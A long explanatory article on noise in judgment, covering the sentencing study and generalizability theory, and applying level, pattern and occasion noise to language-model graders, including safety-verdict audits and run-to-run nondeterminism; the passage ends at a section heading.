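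The book, as quoted by Hai-Jew, says that people who recognise a problem will repeat their earlier answer, both to save effort and to stay consistent. An audit that repeats a memorable case after ten minutes therefore measures memory as well as judgment. Leaving a long gap before repeating the case helps. Fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints again weeks later sometimes changed their opinions, according to strategy+business. Researchers can also search large sets of real decisions for the effects of irrelevant conditions, such as the temperature or the time of day, but this finds only the effects of conditions that someone recorded.

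In *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe another method, judgment analysis, which comes from Egon Brunswik's tradition in psychology and needs no repeated cases. A researcher collects many judgments from one person and fits an equation that predicts them from the facts of each case. The predictable part is the person's policy, and the remainder is inconsistency. If *R* is the correlation between the predicted and actual judgments, the policy accounts for $R^2$ of the variance and inconsistency for $1 - R^2$. Doherty and colleagues equate the policy with stable pattern noise and the inconsistency with occasion noise.

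Neither match is exact, because one person's policy includes what all the judges share. In the table, judge A's averages of 5 and 9 have a variance of 4, and judge B's averages of 10 and 8 have a variance of 1. The mean of those variances is 2.5, which is the stable pattern noise² of 2.25 plus the case variance of 0.25. The 0.25 isn't noise, because it comes from case 2's higher average across the judges.

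The remainder includes everything the equation misses. A manager who always turns down applicants with one unusual combination of traits is perfectly consistent, but under an equation that only adds up separate traits, those rejections would count as inconsistency. In a 1976 study by Roose and Doherty, 16 insurance agency managers assessed candidates for sales jobs from up to 66 pieces of information. When the researchers tested their equations on cases they had held back, *R* ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If all the unexplained variance were inconsistency, it would make up between half and four-fifths of the total. Some of it must come from the equations, which had 66 weights to estimate from 200 cases. A later study by the same researchers checked consistency more directly by having 42 academics set salaries for 175 fictional colleagues, with 25 of the profiles appearing twice.

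### The sentencing study

The book's main example of level and pattern noise is the sentencing study that Kahneman described to Clearer Thinking. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) reported it in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in the autumn of 1979, and the analysis of sentences covers 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen cards describing fictional offenders, with seven facts on each card, and chose a prison term, a period of supervision, a fine, or any combination. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed the lead of others and pleaded guilty to a robbery that netted less than $1,000 and left a victim seriously injured. Half the cards described robberies and half frauds, and the researchers balanced the other facts similarly so that they could separate each fact's effect.

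Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, differences between the judges' averages for 21%, and interactions between judge and case for 34%. The last two make up the squared noise, of which level noise was 38% and pattern noise 62%.

The mean squares published by Clancy and colleagues suggest that all of the 34% is pattern noise, although their paper describes it as a mixture of judge-by-case interactions and interactions between the facts of a case. In one such interaction between facts, a guilty plea went with shorter terms for accomplices but slightly longer ones for ringleaders. The mean squares imply 15 degrees of freedom for the cases, which is what an analyst gets by treating the sixteen offenders as separate cases. In such an analysis, the interactions between facts are already part of the 45%.

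Kahneman and colleagues give the results in years: system noise of 3.4 and level noise of 2.4. That leaves about 2.4 for pattern noise, since 3.4² − 2.4² is roughly 2.4². The 1981 article doesn't contain these figures, and its own analysis of variance leads to a different split. The mean squares are 116 for judges and 12 for the interaction, in squared years, and each judge sentenced sixteen offenders once. So

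$$\text{level noise}^2 = \frac{116 - 12}{16} = 6.5, \qquad \text{pattern noise}^2 = 12$$

Level noise is then about 2.5 years, close to the book's figure, but pattern noise is about 3.5 years and system noise about 4.3. The difference may arise because averaging the sixteen cases' standard deviations gives a lower number than averaging their variances and then taking the square root, especially if judges disagree much more about some offenders than others. The component equations need the average variance. The article's figures make pattern noise clearly larger than level noise in this study, while the book's figures make them about equal.

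No judge sentenced the same offender twice, so the pattern noise of 3.5 years includes both lasting and temporary differences. Any effect of a judge's mood is already in the one sentence that judge gave each offender, so the scatter of single sentences includes occasion noise, although the survey data can't show how much. The model therefore doesn't support Clancy and colleagues' conclusion that their survey probably understated the true disparity because it left out judges' instability over time.

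Some of the disagreement did follow a pattern. The researchers calculated how much of the variance came from judges reacting differently to each fact. If the interaction were random, each fact would account for about a fifteenth of it by chance, or 2.3% of the total variance. The type of offence accounted for 11.7% and the offender's record for 4.8%. The sum of money, the offender's age, the offender's role and the plea each accounted for 2.3% or less. So judges did differ in how they ranked robbery against fraud and in how much a criminal record mattered to them, but the figures for the other four facts are no larger than chance would produce.

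A 1974 study, which gave judges reports based on 20 real federal cases, had already shown the same thing. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a few judges were consistently more severe or more lenient than their colleagues. More importantly, some were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others showed the opposite pattern.

It is unclear how well sixteen cards represent real sentencing. Clancy and colleagues warn that their numbers indicate disagreement but don't measure disparity in real sentences, and concede that judges with more information might have agreed more. Kahneman and colleagues expect real disparity to be greater, because the judges saw simple cases one after another and could easily compare them.

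### Which component is largest

Kahneman and colleagues tentatively suggest that most pattern noise is stable, that this stable part alone is usually larger than level noise, and that occasion noise is small. They name asylum decisions as an exception, where the noise is almost certainly mostly level noise. Length of supervision in the sentencing survey is another exception. The judges' averages accounted for 55% of the variance, interactions for 44%, and differences between the sixteen cases for 1%. Judges evidently had their own habits about supervision and applied them to nearly everyone.

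Occasion noise's place in the ranking is harder to check because few audits repeat cases. Some evidence comes from the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people the same question twice and averaged the two answers. Hai-Jew quotes their finding that asking yourself again gives about a tenth of the gain you would get from asking someone else. In the model, averaging two answers from one judge lowers the expected squared error by half of occasion noise², and averaging one answer from each of two judges lowers it by half of system noise². If Vul and Pashler measured the gains in squared error, then occasion noise² is about 10% of system noise².

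That figure is probably too low, because people who answer again straight away remember what they said. Vul and Pashler found a much larger benefit when people waited before the second guess. The figure also comes from people answering a researcher's questions, which may be a poor guide to radiologists or underwriters. The ranking seems a reasonable first guess for human professionals, but an organisation that needs the figures has to measure them.

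### When a judge knows something the others do not

Suppose four underwriters quote a premium for a warehouse. Three of them say 10. The fourth knows that the warehouse's make of sprinkler tends to fail, and says 18, the correct premium. The average quote is 12, so the bias is −6 and the squared bias is 36. The squared noise is 12, of which 9 comes from the correct quote, and the mean squared error is 48.

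The arithmetic is sound, because noise is a property of the whole set of judgments and the error equation doesn't attribute it to any one underwriter. But eliminating noise can either raise or lower the error. If the company told the fourth underwriter to follow the others, the noise would fall to zero and the mean squared error would rise to 64. If she told the others about the sprinklers and they all quoted 18, both the noise and the error would fall to zero. An audit that measures only the scatter can't distinguish these outcomes.

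Doherty and colleagues raise a broader form of this objection. A policy reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience, and they argue that differences between policies deserve serious examination because they "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion". They also have evidence that policies are real features of people. In a study by Reilly and Doherty, accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and the researchers worked out how much weight each student gave to 19 features of a job. Eleven students later tried to find their own weights in a table covering all 40 participants. Seven succeeded, which would happen by chance about twice in a billion attempts.

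An organisation may still have good reason to want the same judgment from everyone, even when a deviation rests on real knowledge. If the company assigns warehouses at random, only a quarter of them will go to the underwriter who knows about the sprinklers, and the other owners will pay a premium of 10 for the same risk. The company benefits far more from her knowledge once all its underwriters share it. When the true values eventually become known, the company can also check who was right. If claims on the cases where she departs from her colleagues usually turn out closer to her quotes than to theirs, her pattern contains skill. This check isn't possible in sentencing, where no true value becomes known.

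None of this justifies removing stable patterns without examining them first. Doherty and colleagues describe how the American agency that regulates trucking companies examined its own, after finding that fines for identical safety violations differed by region and investigator. In 2005 it brought investigators together and had them independently set fines for a series of cases, much as in a noise audit. A team then fitted an equation to each investigator's fines and showed the group how much weight each member gave to factors such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators hadn't known how much they disagreed or how differently they weighed the factors. Over several rounds they agreed on a common model, which the agency gave to all its investigators on their laptops.

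### A judge who is harsh all day

Suppose a judge sleeps badly and gives every defendant that day an extra year. The extra year is occasion noise, because the same judge would have given the same defendant a shorter sentence the next day. It looks like level noise because it applies to all of that day's cases alike.

An audit's results depend on when it takes place. In the two-judge table, each judge's second answer is 2 higher than the first on both cases, as if the judge had a mild day and then a harsh one. Suppose the auditors see each judge on only one day. If they see A on the harsh day (6 and 10) and B on the mild day (9 and 7), both judges average 8 and the level noise is zero. If they see A on the mild day (4 and 8) and B on the harsh day (11 and 9), the averages are 6 and 10 and level noise² is 4. With both days in the data, level noise² is 1. The interactions are the same in every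 version, so occasion noise distorts only the estimate of level noise.

The sentencing survey has this problem because each judge dealt with all sixteen offenders in one interview, which lasted ninety minutes on average. A judge who was irritable during the interview would look like a generally severe one, so part of the 21% may be occasion noise.

The equations give the right answer if "level" means a judge's average over many occasions. A day's harshness is then still there after subtracting the level, and it falls into pattern noise and its occasion part. It helps to split the occasion residual in two:

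$$e_{ijk} = d_{ik} + r_{ijk}$$

Here $d_{ik}$ is the shift that judge *i* applies to every case on occasion *k*, and $r_{ijk}$ is the part specific to case *j* on that occasion. To estimate them separately, auditors need each judge to assess several cases on each of several days. They also have to decide what counts as an occasion. A judge who is harsh for a whole winter could be having a long bad spell or could have become a harsher judge, because the definition doesn't specify how long a difference must last to be stable.

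### Generalizability theory

Psychologists who study educational tests developed this kind of analysis decades before the book. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. In 1972, Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and two colleagues published *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. According to Brennan (2001), it systematised and extended their earlier research into what became generalizability theory. This theory replaces the single error term with several, one for each source of variation and each interaction, and estimates them by analysis of variance.

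The theory distinguishes the objects of measurement, usually the people taking a test, from facets, which are conditions that might have been different, such as raters, test questions and occasions. In a noise audit, the cases are the objects of measurement, and the judges and occasions are facets. A variance component is the part of the total variance assigned to one source. Level noise² is the component for judges, stable pattern noise² is the component for the judge-by-case interaction, and a judge's harsh day belongs to a judge-by-occasion component. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains that older methods measured different kinds of reliability separately, whereas this theory allows one analysis to estimate all the sources of error, including instability between occasions and mistakes by observers.

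The estimates also show what averaging would achieve. Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, separates the study that estimates the components from the study that uses them to plan a measurement. If *n* judges drawn at random from a large staff each judge a case *m* times, and the occasion residuals are independent, the noise² left in the average is

$$\frac{\text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2}{n} + \frac{\text{occasion noise}^2}{nm}$$

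If the descriptive figures from the two-judge table held for a whole staff, a single judgment would have a noise² of 4.25. Averaging two answers from the same judge would lower it to 3.75, and averaging one answer from each of two judges would lower it to about 2.1. Averaging a thousand answers from one judge would still leave 3.25, because repetition can't remove that judge's level or stable patterns.

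The noise vocabulary adds little to this mathematics, and even the word is not new, since Brennan's paper covers signal-noise ratios. People use the results differently, though. Generalizability theory often summarises them as a coefficient that compares the error with the variance between the people tested. A noise audit reports the error in premiums or years of prison, which executives can compare with what they expected, and the error equation puts it on the same scale as bias. Because noise is defined as unwanted variability, the organisation also has to decide which differences between its judges it will accept.

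The book's equations cover judges, cases and occasions. With the older generalizability theory, an analyst can add a facet for anything else that might have differed, such as the wording of the question or the order of the cases. Each added facet needs its own variation in the data. If every judge in an audit reads the same wording, the audit can't show how much the wording matters.

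## Which part of a language model system counts as the judge

Level, pattern and occasion noise are measured by comparing judges with one another or with themselves, so an auditor must first decide what counts as a judge. In an audit of underwriters, each judge is a person who reads files and quotes premiums, and the same person can be tested again on another day. A language model system has no such obvious unit. Each verdict comes from a model given a particular prompt, in one call among many, often through a company's service that can change the model or the prompt without telling anyone.

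### Four possible judges

The same data can support several choices. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, generated artificial ratings of 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models rate every text under four wordings of the same instructions, five times each, which makes 7,200 ratings. Each rating is a sum of effects:

$$X = \mu + c + m + q + (mq) + (cm) + (cq) + (cmq) + r$$

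Here *c* is the effect of the case, *m* of the model, *q* of the wording and *r* of the individual run. Terms in brackets are interactions, such as (*cm*) between case and model. Kishore chose the sizes of the effects, so they aren't evidence about real models, but they help show how the labels change depending on which part counts as the judge.

The variance between texts isn't noise. The other estimated variances, in squared points on a scale from 0 to 5, are 0.077 for *m*, 0.053 for *q*, 0.009 for (*mq*), 0.154 for (*cm*), 0.052 for (*cq*), 0.072 for (*cmq*) and 0.108 for *r*. They total 0.525. The table divides that total in four ways, for an organisation that uses all the models and wordings.

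| Judge | Level noise² | Stable pattern noise² | Occasion noise² | What disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | *m*: 0.077 | (*cm*): 0.154 | *q*, (*mq*), (*cq*), (*cmq*), *r*: 0.294 | Nothing |
| The configuration (model plus prompt) | *m*, *q*, (*mq*): 0.139 | (*cm*), (*cq*), (*cmq*): 0.278 | *r*: 0.108 | Nothing, unless repeated runs always agree |
| The single run | Inseparable from pattern noise | Inseparable from level noise; the two total 0.525 | None | Occasion noise, because a run happens only once |
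| The whole service | None | None | Everything: 0.525 | Level and stable pattern noise, because there is only one judge |

If the judge is the model, the prompt's wording is one of the conditions that vary between occasions, like the time of day at which a magistrate rules. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to language models in this way, treating models as raters and prompt wordings as occasions.

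If the judge is the configuration, every effect of the wording counts as a lasting property of a judge. Occasion noise² drops from 0.294 to 0.108, although no rating has changed. This choice suits a team that writes one prompt and uses it for thousands of cases. It also helps when repeated runs are uninformative. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a terrible judge would get the same coefficient if it repeated its scores. The paper therefore proposes comparing different phrasings of the instructions.

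Some researchers treat the single run as the judge, perhaps without meaning to take a position on what the judge is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each, and calculated a reliability coefficient that counts each repeat as a separate rater. This would make sense with people, because rater 17 is the same person on every question, but the seventeenth call on one question has no more in common with the seventeenth call on another than with any other call. A rater of this kind has no tendencies that carry over between questions, so the terms "level" and "stable" don't apply to it. When the model and prompt are fixed, the scatter between such raters is what the table calls occasion noise when the configuration is the judge.

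A customer who sends text to a grading service and gets back a score may see only the service. The service is then the only judge, so all the variation in its answers to one case is occasion noise. The amount depends on parts of the service the customer can't see. If the service always used the same model and wording, only the 0.108 would remain. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated requests through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies. This made the service an almost perfectly consistent judge, even though the models behind it were less consistent. Anand also counted one model twice in a panel of judges, because two providers were running the same learned parameters.

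Some other factors are hard to assign to any of these judges. Żatuchin separates four sources of variation in what models recommend: repeated sampling, paraphrase, the identity of the model, and the language of the question. If someone asks for a good bank in German and then in English, the language could count as part of the judge or as part of the case. Which one it is depends on whether the person asking wants the same recommendation in both languages.

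Counting each model as a judge, and having several models judge the same cases, comes closest to a human noise audit. Each model has its own training and lasting tendencies, and can judge the same case more than once. An organisation can also replace one model with another, as it might reassign a case from one person to another.

### Three judges and 141 answers

Messing ran such an audit on AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give dangerous answers. Messing gave four chatbots 36 of the test's prompts, three for each of 12 hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Dropping three refusals left 141 cases, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each answer was safe. Each judge assessed every case eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 360 verdicts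 per case and 50,760 in all, and cost about $12.

The interaction between judge and case accounted for 43.9% of the variance, variation between repeated calls for another 28%, and the interaction between wording and case for about 4%. Messing gives the judge-case share as 44.2% when the total excludes the average effects of judge and temperature, and 43.9% when it includes them, so those two effects together make up less than 1%. Messing interprets this to mean that the judges disagreed about which answers were safe, not about the overall safety rate.

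If the model is the judge, stable pattern noise² is about 57% of system noise², and nearly all the rest is occasion noise. If the configuration is the judge, the interaction between wording and case counts as stable pattern noise instead of occasion noise, which raises the stable share to about 62%. Level noise is negligible either way, whereas it made up 38% of the squared noise in prison terms in the survey of American federal judges.

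Messing's low figure for level noise is compatible with judges who differ noticeably in strictness, because about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". When nearly every verdict is the same, the judges' averages can't be far apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three judges called 3%, 6% and 9% of the answers unsafe. The strictest would flag three times as many answers as the most lenient, yet the variance of the three averages would be 0.0006, about 1% of the total variance of 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056.

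The interaction itself is better supported. The judges all agreed on most answers and disagreed on a small number of borderline cases, but no single judge was responsible for the disagreement. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the interaction still accounted for between 33% and 45% of the variance. Its share was even larger in an analysis on another scale. Messing projects that relying on one judge instead of averaging all three would raise the variance of the estimated safety rate by 106%.

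Messing also checked whether models are wrong more often when they disagree, using 50 answers about political institutions that nine people had judged for favouring one country over another. In the third of cases where verdicts varied least between models, prompts and temperatures, the verdicts always matched the human majority. In the third where they varied most, they matched it 55% of the time. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because when verdicts on a yes/no question split, some of them must be wrong. The match with the human majority on the least varied cases is more informative, because the models could have all agreed on the wrong verdict.

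### Single ratings and averages

The same three judges also assessed the politics of 150 answers written by four chatbots. In one version they rated how conservative each answer was, from 1 to 5, and in another they chose between two answers. Each version used 54,000 calls. The appendix gives the shares of variance for a single judgment. They are shown here beside the safety results, with the smaller sources left out.

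| Source of variance | Safety verdicts | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases within a topic | 18% | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judges' averages (level) | under 1% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Judge-by-case interaction | 43.9% | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Repeated calls | 28% | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Level noise isn't the largest source of disagreement in any column. The main text of Messing's paper attributes 73% of the "exploitable" variance in the 1-to-5 ratings to the judges' averages, but that percentage concerns how far a developer could inflate a benchmark's average score by trying many set-ups and reporting the best one. Averaging over 150 cases divides the judge-by-case interaction by 150, which takes it from 12.8% to less than 0.1% of the original total. The 1.7% from level noise doesn't shrink, because a judge who is half a point too generous on every case is still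 half a point too generous on average. Level noise can therefore be a trivial part of the disagreement about one answer and still be the main reason two judges give a benchmark different totals.

Level noise is large in the choices between two answers, even for a single judgment. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked answer A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. These differences may have little to do with politics. The judges picked the second answer 66% of the time even after Messing balanced the order, so some of the level noise is probably a difference in how strongly each model favors the second answer.

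### Studies that separate level from pattern, and one that does not

Messing's design can isolate level noise, stable pattern noise and the variation between repeats, because every judge assessed every case many times. Other studies with several judges often can't separate all three.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration, such as summarising official documents. GPT-4o Mini graded the outputs for several of their measures, so they tested how much the choice of grader mattered. They had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 outputs per task ten times, and had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each grade a common set of 200. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between GPT-4o Mini's repeats, depending on the measure, and 0.100 to 0.221 between the three models. Dalerci and colleagues conclude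 that the variance between judges is two to four times the variance within one, but those figures are ratios of standard deviations. The ratios of the variances are about five to seventeen.

This comparison shows that most of the disagreement doesn't come from rerunning the grader, at least if the other two models are about as steady as GPT-4o Mini. It doesn't separate level noise from pattern noise, because both widen the spread between the three models' scores. The paper's other results suggest that both are present. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral's average was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823, which is a difference in level. The models also ranked the outputs differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.68 depending on the measure, whereas a difference in level alone would have left the rankings nearly the same.

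The disputed outputs suggest how one grading habit can produce both level noise and pattern noise. GPT-4o Mini tended to call an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. The stricter rule lowers scores only for answers that rely on an inference, so it lowers the average and also makes the two graders disagree much more about some outputs than others.

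*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) isolates level noise but not the other components. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, ten times. All five then graded every answer, including their own, from 1 to 10. For each answering model, the researchers calculated how far each judge's average lay from the panel's. The variance left after removing these differences and the differences between answers combines judge-by-case interaction with run-to-run variance, because each judge graded each answer only once.

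On answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five answering models, the judges' averages had a variance of 0.95 and the remainder a variance of 1.49, so level noise was 39% of the squared noise. For the other four models it was between 31% and 40%. On MindEval, a test made of simulated mental-health conversations, it was between 39% and 80% for the five models. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the judges' averages account for more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, but this figure, like Messing's 73%, refers to the average over the whole test. For Qwen, the judges' averages make up 22% of the variance of one grade and 96% of the variance of an average over 80 questions.

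The "level" figure in this analysis includes some pattern noise, because Zhu and colleagues calculated it separately for each answering model and the judges weren't equally strict with all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen's answers 1.14 points below the panel but GPT-5.2's only 0.23 below. The five separate figures for level noise² average 0.53. If we pool the answers of all five models, using the published averages, the judges' overall means range from about 7.6 for GPT-5.2 to 9.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and level noise² is about 0.32. The difference of 0.21 is pattern noise, which comes from judges differing over which models' answers they mark down.

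Leniency rankings also differ between tests. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. For someone who uses Gemini on both kinds of material, this is a judge-by-case interaction, though on either test alone its leniency or harshness would look like a general trait. Similarly, the federal judges who were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders would have seemed generally lenient or generally harsh in a study of only one of those crimes.

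*CyclicJudge* proposes rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers and their average offsets cancel. With five grades per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which model came first 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20%. More grades from the single judge didn't help. Rotation cancels only level noise, though, so the interactions remain in the scores and shrink only as the number of grades grows.

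### Whether models are interchangeable

Nobody draws a grader at random from the world's language models, yet the analysis so far treats a handful of models as interchangeable, like the insurer's underwriters. Messing instead treats models as fixed choices, "with no meaningful population to sample from".

The objection is sound as a warning about estimates. Kishore's variance between models was 0.077, but with only three models, the 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper end would mean a standard deviation of two points on a scale from 0 to 5, so the data hardly constrain what a fourth model would do. Adding models would help less than their number suggests, because models from one company are not independent draws. In Anand's study, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges within a family, once differences in how they used the scale were removed.

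Estimates also change with the list of models the researcher considers eligible. Anand measured how well judges could tell chatbots apart on MT-Bench questions. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the real variance between chatbots and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance from judges favouring different chatbots, the reliability of one judge with unlimited questions is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Reliability was 0.80 for six current judges. Adding three more (a deliberately weak model, an old one, and the duplicate from another provider) lowered it to 0.60. Each figure is correct only for the judges it covers, not for language model judges in general.

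Measuring level and pattern noise doesn't require a population of judges. An organisation with three approved models can calculate how much those three differ without generalising to others. Zhu and colleagues do this by defining each judge's offset relative to the rest of the panel. Whether the differences are unwanted is more important, and depends on whether the organisation would have accepted any of the models for the job.

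Often, a user could reasonably have chosen a different model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* repeated a common method for estimating which occupations AI will affect, using three leading models with the same scoring rules. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The choice of model also changed an estimated effect on American counties from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. An economist might reasonably have picked any of the three, so the published finding would have depended on a choice that was close to random. Buyers may not choose much more carefully. Dalerci and colleagues say, from their experience with German public bodies, that press coverage of new releases and a preference for domestic providers often decide which model an office gets, though they are describing models for office work in general, not just judging. In Messing's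 audit of political answers, 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature agreed with the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, and someone who picked one arbitrarily wouldn't know where in that range it fell.

The reply doesn't apply to a team that has chosen one judge for a reason. Dalerci and colleagues kept GPT-4o Mini as their only grader, named it on the benchmark's website and argued that its strictness may suit public administration, where unsupported statements do harm. Within their benchmark, Llama's milder grades are not noise, because nobody would have used them. Kishore draws the same distinction statistically. When the simulated ratings are averaged over four wordings and three models, their reliability is 0.93 if the models are treated as a sample of capable models, and 0.98 if those three models are treated as the whole instrument. The second figure is higher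 because it counts the interaction between model and text as part of what is being measured rather than as error, so it supports only claims about this panel's ratings.

Some of the disagreement in Messing's panel may reflect differences in ability rather than noise, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model than the other two. Messing therefore had nine models, in three groups of three, judge 24 of the safety cases. The judge-by-case interaction accounted for 23.8% of the variance in the original trio, 28.3% in a group of models with openly available parameters, and 60.6% in a group of leading commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

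So matching the judges by capability didn't remove the disagreement, and Messing concludes that it is genuine. The ranking of the groups is less certain. The figures are shares of variance, not amounts, and the commercial models' share is high partly because variation between repeated calls made up only 8.5% of their variance, against 17.8% for the original trio. Twenty-four cases are also too few to rank the groups reliably when the disagreement comes from a handful of borderline answers. The original trio's share was 43.9% on the full set and 23.8% on these 24 cases.

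## Run-to-run variance as occasion noise

A language model that gives an essay a 7 and then, on an identical request, an 8 is much like a teacher who marks the same essay differently on Monday and Thursday. The argument for calling both occasion noise has four premises: the judge is the same, the case is the same, the verdicts differ, and the cause of the difference has nothing to do with the case. The variation is unwanted because its cause is irrelevant. By contrast, a radiologist who reads a scan differently after learning something new about the disease has a good reason to change her mind.

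The judge here is the configuration (model plus prompt), with its sampling settings fixed. Each call to it is a run.

### How an early word can change the verdict

Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next probabilities, so an early random pick can affect everything that follows.

Suppose a model has to choose between two parties in a free-speech case and explains its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In 40% of runs it opens with the state's interest in the restriction, and then it finds for the first party 90% of the time. In the other 60% it opens with the speaker's rights or with an earlier ruling, 30% each, and after either opening it finds for the first party only 10% of the time. Its overall chance of finding for the first party is

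$$0.4\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.1 + 0.3\times 0.1 = 0.42$$

If a verdict for the first party scores 1 and a verdict for the second scores 0, the variance between runs is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. Among runs with the same opening, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the choice of opening accounts for the remaining 0.154, or 63% of the total.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, the software picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random (greedy decoding). Qwen3's answers about Richard Feynman still varied between runs at this setting, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding and server traffic.

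Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do a very large number of additions to produce each score.

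Rounding affects consistency because the chip doesn't always add numbers in the same order. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums, so other people's traffic changes the last digits of the scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrated this with one prompt and a small Qwen3 model. When the prompt ran in a batch with seven copies of itself, the text differed from the original starting at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, the text stayed the same. The experiment shows that batching can change an answer, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

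A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), one run continues the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" and another with "butter", and the rest of the recipe may then differ. Models that write out long chains of reasoning seem especially prone to this, because their two leading tokens are often nearly tied, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

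Engineers can keep the order of addition constant. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

### Two legal tests with very different results

Two studies from 2025 gave language models each legal case 20 times. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 American appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each into a page of facts and arguments with the names changed, then asked three other models, at temperature zero, which party should win. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

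Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025), in *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model to rule on 40 Supreme Court cases, 20 times each. Their consistency score for a case is the share of runs that gave the more common verdict, so it can't fall below 0.5. Averaged over the cases, Llama scored 1.00 and DeepSeek 0.985. Their accuracy against the real outcomes was 0.475 and 0.45, respectively.

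Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used a strict one, counting a question as unstable if even one of its 20 runs disagreed with the rest. A model that finds for one party 95% of the time has a 64% chance of producing a conflict in 20 runs, but only a 23% chance in five. DeepSeek's 0.985 means that 12 of its 800 verdicts went against the majority for their case. Those 12 could come from anywhere between 2 and 12 cases, so by the stricter measure DeepSeek was unstable on 5% to 30% of cases, a range that includes Claude's 10.6%. Llama gave the same verdict in every run of each case, so the choice of measure can't explain its result.

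The prompts also put the verdict in different places. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told the models to think step by step, then used a second call to extract the verdict. Ng and colleagues told theirs to begin with TRUE or FALSE and then give reasons. A verdict that comes first can't depend on the reasoning written after it, which fits Ng and colleagues' observation that the reasons varied between runs while the verdicts stayed the same. The variation in the reasons also makes it unlikely that the service was returning stored copies of one reply.

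Other differences between the studies may have pushed the results in the same direction. Real judges had disagreed on all the appeals cases, while Ng and colleagues chose their cases partly for the length of the recorded facts and kept the parties' names. The studies also used different models, and Ng and colleagues don't report the temperature. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Based only on the mechanism, I'd guess that the position of the verdict matters a good deal.

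In the appeals study, a legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on one question. None of the analyses was unsound, but the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently in each run. For example, the models upheld one restriction on commercial speech when they found it no broader than necessary, and struck it down when they found it too broad.

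### How often models contradict themselves when grading

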